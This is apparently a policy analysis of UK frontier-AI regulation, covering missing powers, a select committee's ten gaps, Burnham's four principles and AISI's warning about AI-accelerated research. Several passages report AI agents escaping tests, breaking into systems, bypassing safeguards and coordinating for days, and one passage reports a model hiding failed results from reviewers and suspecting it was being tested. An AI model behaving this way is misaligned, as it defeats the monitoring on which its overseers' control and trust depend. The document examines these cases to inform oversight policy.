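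Ministers also seem to have no ready power to delay a release. In January 2026 an MP asked how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a frontier model if AISI judged that it posed a serious risk of helping users develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In his reply, published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan named no power to do so. He said that AI should be regulated at the point of use, that the Procurement Act 2023 could keep risky suppliers out of public sector contracts, and that a range of legislation protected against chemical and biological incidents.

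So if AISI found such a danger and the company disagreed, the company could still lawfully release the model. The government could refuse to buy it and could prosecute anyone who used it to prepare an attack. It could also complain in public, which might well be enough to stop the release.

Ministers have some related powers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block a takeover of a British AI company but not the release of a model. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows temporary emergency regulations when a grave emergency is happening or about to happen. A minister might try to use it against a model that was already causing serious harm, but it would be a poor basis for acting on a worrying test result, and the regulations lapse after 30 days.

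Regulators that each cover one field enforce most of the law that applies to AI. The table shows roughly who holds which powers.

| What the government might want to do | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| Test a model before release | No right of access without the company's consent |
| Delay the release of a model that could help someone make a weapon | Narayan named no such power when asked |
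| Keep a risky supplier out of public services | Procurement Act 2023 |
| Act against illegal content on online services | Online Safety Act, enforced by Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Check AI in a medical device before it goes on sale | Medical device rules, enforced by the medicines regulator |
| Stop the misuse of personal data in training | Data protection law, enforced by the Information Commissioner |
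| Find out that an agent has escaped from a company's tests | No general duty on AI developers to report it |
| Limit the use of an unreleased model to build its successor | No specific controls |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, found problems even in the areas that regulators do cover. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates them, so some victims have no means of redress. The committee had been working on this long before Coxon resigned, and its examples are discrimination, surveillance and sexual deepfakes rather than extinction. But it also concluded that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems", which bears on his warning.

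The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill a few of the gaps. Ministers have included data centres, whose operators would have to manage cyber threats. Ministers say the aim is to protect the buildings and networks from attack, so an inspector would have no particular reason to ask what model a customer was training there.

### The committee's report of 18 November

Byrne's committee agreed its first report on AI safety only four weeks after the hearing. The committee told ministers that the system was inadequate, even though seven of its eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party.

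The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) opens with the economic case for AI. Using OECD estimates, the committee suggests that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee argues that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, so safety rules would support growth. This is a shrewd argument to make to a government that talks about AI mainly in terms of growth, but it supports rules about chatbots and deepfakes just as well as rules about superintelligence.

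The committee found ten gaps. Several concern the period before a release: nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, AISI has no statutory right to see models, companies' safety claims don't have to be independently verified, and companies don't have to produce evidence that a model is safe. Controls on training, containment and internal use are insufficient. When something goes wrong, reporting it is not compulsory, there is no power to restrict or halt deployment, and liability and redress are inadequate. The committee also found weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed and weak protection for whistleblowers.

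Defining acceptable risk may be the hardest of these, since everything else depends on it. A regulator that can stop a dangerous model needs to know what counts as dangerous. In the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. For some dangers, Parliament could agree on a test, such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Hubinger's 10% would be much harder to deal with, because no test yet measures the chance that a future system will escape control.

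Irreversible release mainly means releasing open-weight models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model and run it without the developer's permission. The committee singled out Chinese companies, which publish more and more of these models. A British power to halt deployment would have little effect on these models, because it could stop a British hospital or bank from using one but not a criminal who had already downloaded it.

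The committee did not think that any single type of law would be enough. It proposed five approaches together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a set of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are breached
- criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety.

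The duty to prevent harm would resemble the general duty British employers already have to protect people from the risks of their work, where the law leaves much of the detail to the employer. It would make an AI company responsible for finding dangers that Parliament had not foreseen, which suits a technology that changes every few months. But courts often decide what a general duty required only after someone has been hurt. That would be too late for the catastrophe Coxon feared, so the duty would need the powers of access and stopping alongside it.

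The report's summary does not name Coxon. The committee blames the damage to public trust on the incidents in which agents broke out of tests, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. Byrne's September letter shows that the resignation helped prompt the hearing, but the case for legislation rests on earlier events.

The government ordinarily has two months to answer a select committee, so it has until 18 January 2027. Ministers have already indicated some of their views. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that principles the prime minister announced on 30 November picked up many of the committee's own. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

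### Labour's manifesto and the regulation for growth bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised more than this, committing the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes the passage in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and argues that the promise has since become more urgent. The wording was fairly exact for a manifesto. The rules would be compulsory, apply to a few companies, and cover how those companies developed models as well as how people used them.

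The new government repeated the idea more cautiously in the King's Speech of July 2024, and a minister was still promising AI legislation a year later. But in July 2026, when a minister was asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords, she said the government was bringing forward a regulation for growth bill to make sure the regulatory environment "drives the growth we need". In the exchange, which Westminster Brief reproduces, she did not say the bill would place any duty on developers of frontier models.

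Peers were not satisfied. One pointed out that AISI could not compel companies to engage with it, and accused the government of a "wait and see" attitude. Another asked whether Britain would follow Australia, which he said was adopting mandatory standards for AI. The minister told a third that the government would act if it found gaps in the law.

As ministers have described them, neither that bill nor the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would keep the manifesto promise. The first is about growth, and the second mostly regulates organisations that might suffer cyberattacks. Labour has until the next general election, due by August 2029, to keep the promise another way.

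In March Narayan told an MP who had asked about loss of control that the government would legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist", according to Parallel Parliament. A parliamentary committee has now listed ten gaps after taking evidence from AISI and the companies. Ministers who dispute the list would have to say which gaps are not serious.

### Regulating the use or the model

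The government favours regulating AI at the point of use because the same model might be used to discover a drug or plan a school lesson, and the dangers are different in each. A medicines regulator knows how to judge the first use but has no special knowledge of the second. This approach also spares harmless products from requirements written for dangerous ones. It is sensible for most of what people do with AI today.

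Critics reply that some faults are in the model itself. If a model is easy to jailbreak, every business that builds on it inherits the weakness, and few can repair it. Ritchie argues that asking the developer once is more efficient than asking thousands of intermediaries. He compares this with road safety, where the law governs both how people drive and what safety features a car must have. The Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly complains that developers can pass liability on to the less powerful organisations that deploy their systems.

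Ritchie proposes making AI companies' existing promises enforceable. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, most of the leading companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, test them before release and be open with governments about the results. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below an acceptable threshold, and enforcing that promise would mean giving someone the power to block a model's development or deployment.

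One serious objection is that a regulator might frighten companies away from AISI. A developer that now shares an awkward test result in confidence might withhold it if it could lead to a fine. Ritchie suggests keeping the two bodies separate and strictly limiting what AISI may pass on. That would protect AISI's relationship with companies, but the regulator would not automatically learn of the dangers AISI had found. Some exception for the gravest results seems unavoidable, and it might still discourage companies from sharing them.

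He also doubts that cooperation will last without a law. Companies currently get free expert testing from AISI, but as models become more dangerous, a warning from AISI might be used against a company in a negligence case. That gives its lawyers a reason to prefer not to know about the risks.

Reynolds argued instead that a British law could do little to slow progress, because the United States and China develop most frontier models, and that it might leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to models before commercial release, comparing this to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She also contrasted worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year with AISI's £80 million.

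Reynolds's worry is plausible. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, a much larger market than Britain, and blamed uncertainty about European rules. But keeping testing voluntary did not secure Britain's access to models in June, when Washington cut off Fable and Mythos, or in September, when AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and restrict the model on the European market, yet Anthropic and OpenAI still do business there. Reynolds also seems to have confused a law that requires testing with one that slows development. A law could make companies submit models for testing without slowing their development much.

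Britain may lose little by going without a model that is too dangerous to sell. Ritchie accepts that a powerful model can help defenders, for instance by finding flaws in software before criminals do. He doubts this holds for biological weapons, because an attacker can keep trying until a virus works, while a delayed vaccine comes too late for many people. But keeping such a model out of Britain would not protect the country from a pandemic that began abroad, so Ritchie also wants international rules.

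The case for regulating only the use of AI is weakest for recursive self-improvement, which a company could pursue on its own servers without releasing a product, serving a customer or involving a sector regulator. To cover it, Parliament would have to regulate training and internal use, the fourth of the committee's ten gaps. Parliament has little power over a laboratory in San Francisco but more over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Britain could require DeepMind to report incidents and admit inspectors without waiting for a treaty, although its American owner could move the most sensitive work abroad.

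## Britain's four principles and its plans for the G20

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence for the first time to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He spoke at length about AI systems that might build their own successors, a subject missing from his reported answers in September. Byrne, Onwurah and Sobel were there. The government had turned down Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. Burnham called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

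The MPs first raised the cyber-attack of Friday 27 November on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Officials took services offline, following a plan they had rehearsed. Payments continued and there was no evidence so far of stolen personal data, but people could not make or update claims online.

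Byrne then asked how Britain would defend itself against people who attack it with AI, and what it would do about AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. The first danger involves people using AI as a tool, which is what happened at the DWP, as far as Burnham described it. The second is a loss of control, in which a system does something nobody wanted, and better passwords or more arrests would not help much. Burnham answered both parts together, so his announcement covers both cyber defence and recursive self-improvement.

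He read out two passages from a letter AISI had sent him the day before, said humans had to remain in control of the technology, and listed four principles as a starting point for international talks. Downing Street published AISI's letter that afternoon and a two-page follow-up from the prime minister, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, that evening (Burnham, 2026).

### AISI's letter of 29 November

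In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. Yet researchers had "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). If AI systems take over more of the research, progress could accelerate just as people become less able to check the work.

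De Zoete and Burnikell thought that, if development continued as it was, AI might advance faster than people's ability to supervise it, but they "remain highly uncertain". They were also unsure how far AI development would accelerate, and whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". Their uncertainty is therefore a reason for governments to prepare early, since proof may come too late, though it doesn't settle how much a government should give up for safety in the meantime.

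Some of their evidence came from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. This does not show that the agents achieved twice as much as the researchers, because agents can use a lot of computing power without producing much of value. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The percentage depends on what the company counts as leading, but a generous definition would not by itself explain such a steep rise in six months.

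METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published an outside estimate on 5 November after investigating Anthropic with unusually deep access. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

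A doubling in the speed of research matters because it could compound. Suppose a new generation of models takes a year to build, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next would take six months and the one after that three. If this pattern continued, every later generation would arrive within two years of the start. It probably wouldn't continue, because experiments take time and companies have a limited number of chips. METR found no bottleneck at twice the old speed, but that is weak evidence that there is none at ten times.

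Anthropic had made a similar statement to investors in the filing for its share listing, writing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company's safety policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She also writes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. AISI's "highly uncertain" is easier to defend, because nobody has yet seen this process go beyond its first stage.

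### The causes Burnham gave

Burnham's reasons for speaking out included AISI's advice, his talks with the laboratories and with other leaders, and a rise in cyber-attacks. In the fuller transcript that Byrne published, Burnham said that some people in the laboratories had told the government "intervention is needed" and that even they were becoming worried.

Burnham had called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do. AISI dated its letter the following day, and Burnham told MPs he had taken "considerable advice" before making his statement. So the letter probably put in writing what he had already heard and gave him something to publish.

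Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. November's total was therefore more than six times the monthly average for that period. The increase is hard to interpret because he did not give the numbers, so it could have been from five a month to 35 or from 500 to 3,500. Victims may also have become quicker to suspect AI, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The government was worried enough for Narayan to advise people on 2 December to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

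Burnham did not mention Coxon when he explained why he was acting, and neither did Downing Street. Byrne's question suggests a more recent cause, since he spoke of an urgent debate "over the past month" about companies using AI to improve AI. METR's report and Anthropic's filing both date from early November, whereas Coxon had resigned almost twelve weeks before the hearing. Coxon may have had some indirect influence. Burnham had said in September that insiders' warnings had made him think again, and he consulted Amodei, who largely agreed with Coxon.

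Burnham had also moved closer to Coxon and Hubinger's concerns. On 9 September he had acknowledged risks to national security. Now he described AI that improves itself in ways people might not understand or be able to control. He told MPs that AI was at a tipping point and could become a technology that "creates significant harm", which is still a much milder warning than saying it could kill everyone.

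### Human control

Burnham's first principle was "control at every level", meaning that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.

Nobody can fully comply with this today. If no known method makes a model consistently behave as its developers intend, a strict reading would rule out every frontier model, including those Burnham wants for health research. He is very unlikely to have meant that. A more practical reading is that a company must notice when a system misbehaves and stop it before it does serious damage.

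To notice problems, a company first has to record what its agents do. Staff cannot read millions of records, so another model reads them and passes suspicious ones to a person. AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that this kind of review can be unreliable. Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, according to Faisal. When it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, it missed them in 51%. It may have done worse because it accepted the explanations it read there.

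AISI also found that Astra hid failed results from reviewers, and that in 85% of runs it suspected it was being examined. A company cannot assume that a model will behave as well when it thinks nobody is looking, which is a problem for any rule on control that relies on test results.

Stopping a system is easier if it is still running on the company's own computers. Someone needs the authority to cut off its network access and computing power, and the company must be sure no copies exist elsewhere. But being able to shut a system down helps only once somebody notices a problem, and the agents that coordinated with each other over the summer did so for days.

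The nearest existing commitment is the companies' promise in Seoul to keep risks below an acceptable threshold, but each company chose its own. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses such as recruitment, but that rule is a poor fit for a model doing research inside the company that built it. To give Burnham's principle force, governments would have to agree on minimum standards, such as how many violations a monitoring system may miss and how quickly a company must be able to shut down its agents.

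### Transparency and incident reporting

Under the second principle, developers would tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents "rapidly". Burnham gave no deadline and did not define "incident".

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but mainly from the organisations that suffer them. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a British data centre, the data centre would have to report the attack, perhaps without knowing who was behind it. The bill, as ministers have described it, would not require the developer to disclose that the agent was its own. Burnham's principle would require that disclosure, which would be more useful than the data centre's report for preventing a repeat, because only the developer knows what the agent was supposed to be doing.

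The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days. But California's definition counts a loss of control mainly when someone dies or is injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. Negotiators could start from these laws and widen the definition to include escapes, unauthorised copying and attempts to deceive monitors, whether or not anyone is harmed.

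Incident reports would not be enough to monitor recursive self-improvement, which might cause no incidents until very late. Governments would also need regular figures on how much research AI systems are doing, measured the same way at each company. AISI's letter shows why, since OpenAI's figure on pay and Anthropic's 26% cannot be compared. Anthropic's statement about acceleration appeared in a document for investors, where American law punishes misleading claims. If companies had a similar duty to governments, they might disclose more than they would in response to an appeal for openness.

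### Independent verification

Burnham's third principle was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. Some laboratories have already let such experts in. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside a large bank year-round. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

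OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The White House Accord also includes outside auditors for six American companies.

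Evaluators can learn more from working inside a company. An evaluator who receives a finished model for two weeks can test what it does, but cannot see how staff use it to work on the next model or whether anybody follows up warnings from the monitoring system. METR's investigation of acceleration needed inside access because the most important evidence was about how Anthropic works.

Redactions reduce what everyone else learns from an outside review. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.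 A minister reading the public version would have had to take METR's word for this. On 30 November Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence.

The comparison with bank examiners also fails because METR lacks their authority. A bank cannot end an examiner's posting because it dislikes the findings, and its regulator can order changes, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. To comply with a serious version of Burnham's principle, a company would have to accept evaluators it did not choose, show them models it uses only internally, and let them report uncensored to at least one government. Burnham proposed much less. He asked companies to work with AISI and made its expertise available to them.

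### AI for public good

Under the fourth and vaguest principle, Burnham wanted people to be able to trust that AI would do good rather than harm. It should serve science and medicine, and "bad actors" should not be able to get hold of it. He said developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors.

A company could comply with the second half by checking who its customers are and releasing its models' most dangerous abilities to only a few of them. Anthropic already offers Mythos only to vetted organisations. It is less clear how a company would comply with the first half. For example, a company that makes a model for drug discovery and also sells it to advertisers has not obviously broken any rule.

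If applied strictly, the principle also conflicts with open-weight models, such as those Chinese companies publish and the one Macron proposed, because their developers cannot choose who uses them. Negotiators would have to either exempt open models, which would give criminals an easy way round the rule, or ask China and France to give up models they value. Burnham did not say which he preferred.

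It also matters who decides which actors are good, because American and British officials might disagree about a British testing institute.

### Mythos 5.1 under the four principles

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. A useful test of the four principles is how they would have applied to that release if every G20 government had already adopted Burnham's wording.

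On control, Anthropic could have pointed to its own simulations, in which Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, but the principle sets no limit, and Anthropic could have answered that its staff were able to monitor and stop the model. On transparency, Anthropic had disclosed the result. It would not have had to explain why AISI was left out, because the principle covers risks and incidents, not the choice of testers.

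The principle of independent verification looks more promising for AISI, but Anthropic may already have met it. According to the Financial Times report that Davey raised with Burnham, comparable American organisations received the model before its release. If they tested it properly, independent experts had checked it. Anthropic was also arguably following the fourth principle well by limiting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, so it could have kept to all four principles and still acted as it did.

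Governments might agree on a more specific rule, for example that each country's testing institute may examine a frontier model for four weeks before release. Under that rule, AISI would have had Mythos 5.1 from early August and could have checked whether the improvement held up in its own tests, though it would still have had no power to delay the launch.

Even that rule would fail if Washington forbade the transfer. In a June House of Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer complained that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act on the American order. A company in that position will obey its own government over the British one. So AISI also needs an American promise not to block testing by allies, or at least to share what American testers find. The second promise would be easier to get but less useful, since AISI could not try attacks the Americans had not thought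 of.

### What the government set in motion

Burnham and Downing Street attached several actions to the principles. Some had happened by 30 November, while others depend on foreign governments.

- Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. It should be able to settle disagreements between ministers who want faster adoption and those responsible for safety, which Narayan's split job could not do.
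- AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where the United States will hand the presidency to Britain.
- Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its presidency. Leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027.
- Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI within days.
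- AISI will make its skills available to other countries, as well as to companies that want independent evaluation.
- The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review.
- Officials will investigate the DWP attack and review every department's cyber defences. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December.

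The money is the firmest of these commitments, but Downing Street did not say how much would go to testing. Most of the purposes it listed concern attacks by people using AI. Schools and hospitals will be better protected, which is worthwhile whatever one thinks of Coxon, but that protection would not slow or supervise a laboratory automating its own research.

The government promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include a commitment to review whether its rules should cover government services. Without the amendment, the bill would apparently not apply to the DWP, the department whose systems had just been attacked. The amendment would not change that until the review ended and ministers acted on it.

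The Manchester Compact is an agreement that Britain still hopes to reach, in line with Burnham's promise in September to seek a deal through the G20. He told MPs that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and that the principles were meant to start a conversation. The King had also helped by bringing people together on the subject, with work at Ditchley Park, a country house that hosts policy conferences, and a session due at the palace.

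G7 foreign ministers met on 9 and 10 November, before Burnham announced the principles, and discussed AI safety risks and international approaches to governing AI. Chris Elmore described the talks this way in the Foreign Office's answer to Reed on 3 December, and did not mention any agreement. He called AISI's forthcoming standards "technical", which suggests they may deal more with how to test models than with when to stop building them.

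David Reed had asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed with his American counterparts Anthropic's decision to pause its next frontier model, and proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development on safety grounds. Elmore replied that the two countries talked regularly about AI, but he did not say whether they had discussed either subject. He also neither confirmed nor disputed that Anthropic had paused a release. An American power to halt development would do more to address Coxon's fear than anything Britain can adopt by itself, so it is a pity that Elmore answered the question about it so generally.

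### Doubts about British influence

Britain is asking other countries to accept rules it has not made for itself. The government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and Reynolds has rejected compulsory independent testing at home. In October, Breese (2026) noted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were presenting Britain as a leader while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham has since answered part of that by naming recursive self-improvement as a danger, but he has not said what a company must do or what happens if it refuses.

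Supporters of the government's order of work can cite the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Britain had no AI law when Rishi Sunak hosted it, yet the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration recognising serious risks from frontier AI. A host needs the participants' trust more than it needs a model law. But the declaration was not binding. If Britain now wants commitments on independent checks, its negotiators will eventually have to explain why Parliament has not passed an AI law.

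A second doubt concerns AISI, Britain's main asset in the talks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think AISI has been highly effective but that its way of working is under threat, because it relies on the laboratories' goodwill to see models before release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. After AISI evaluated a preview of Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many other governments were "extremely interested" in learning from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). They were interested because AISI had seen a model they had not, so their interest will probably fade if the laboratories stop sharing their best models.

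Britain could still have real influence over how testing is done, even if it can't force anyone to submit to it. Ten other countries have set up institutes like AISI, often with British help, and safety organisations around the world use AISI's testing tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see a chance for AISI to prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier companies. If all these institutes ran the same tests and asked for the same reports, companies would face one set of requests instead of eleven and have less reason to complain about paperwork.

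The United States is the biggest obstacle to the compact. G20 leaders reach agreements by consensus, so Trump can block it or weaken it until it requires nothing. He told the UN in September that he rejected international control of AI. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, neither of which signed the September call, and Britain will set the agenda. Burnham was already adapting his language, describing his aim as global "guardrails" and noting that the word was Trump's. Washington might accept a compact that each government enforces at home, but it is much less likely to accept foreign evaluators inside American laboratories.

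Britain may also run out of time. Barker suggests that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. Even if it holds, the Miami and Manchester summits are about eleven months apart. If AI keeps advancing at twice its earlier rate, as METR estimated it was doing in November, laboratories will make nearly two years of progress at the old rate before leaders meet to sign anything. AISI's standards could be useful much sooner, because companies and other institutes can adopt a test or an incident form without waiting for a compact.
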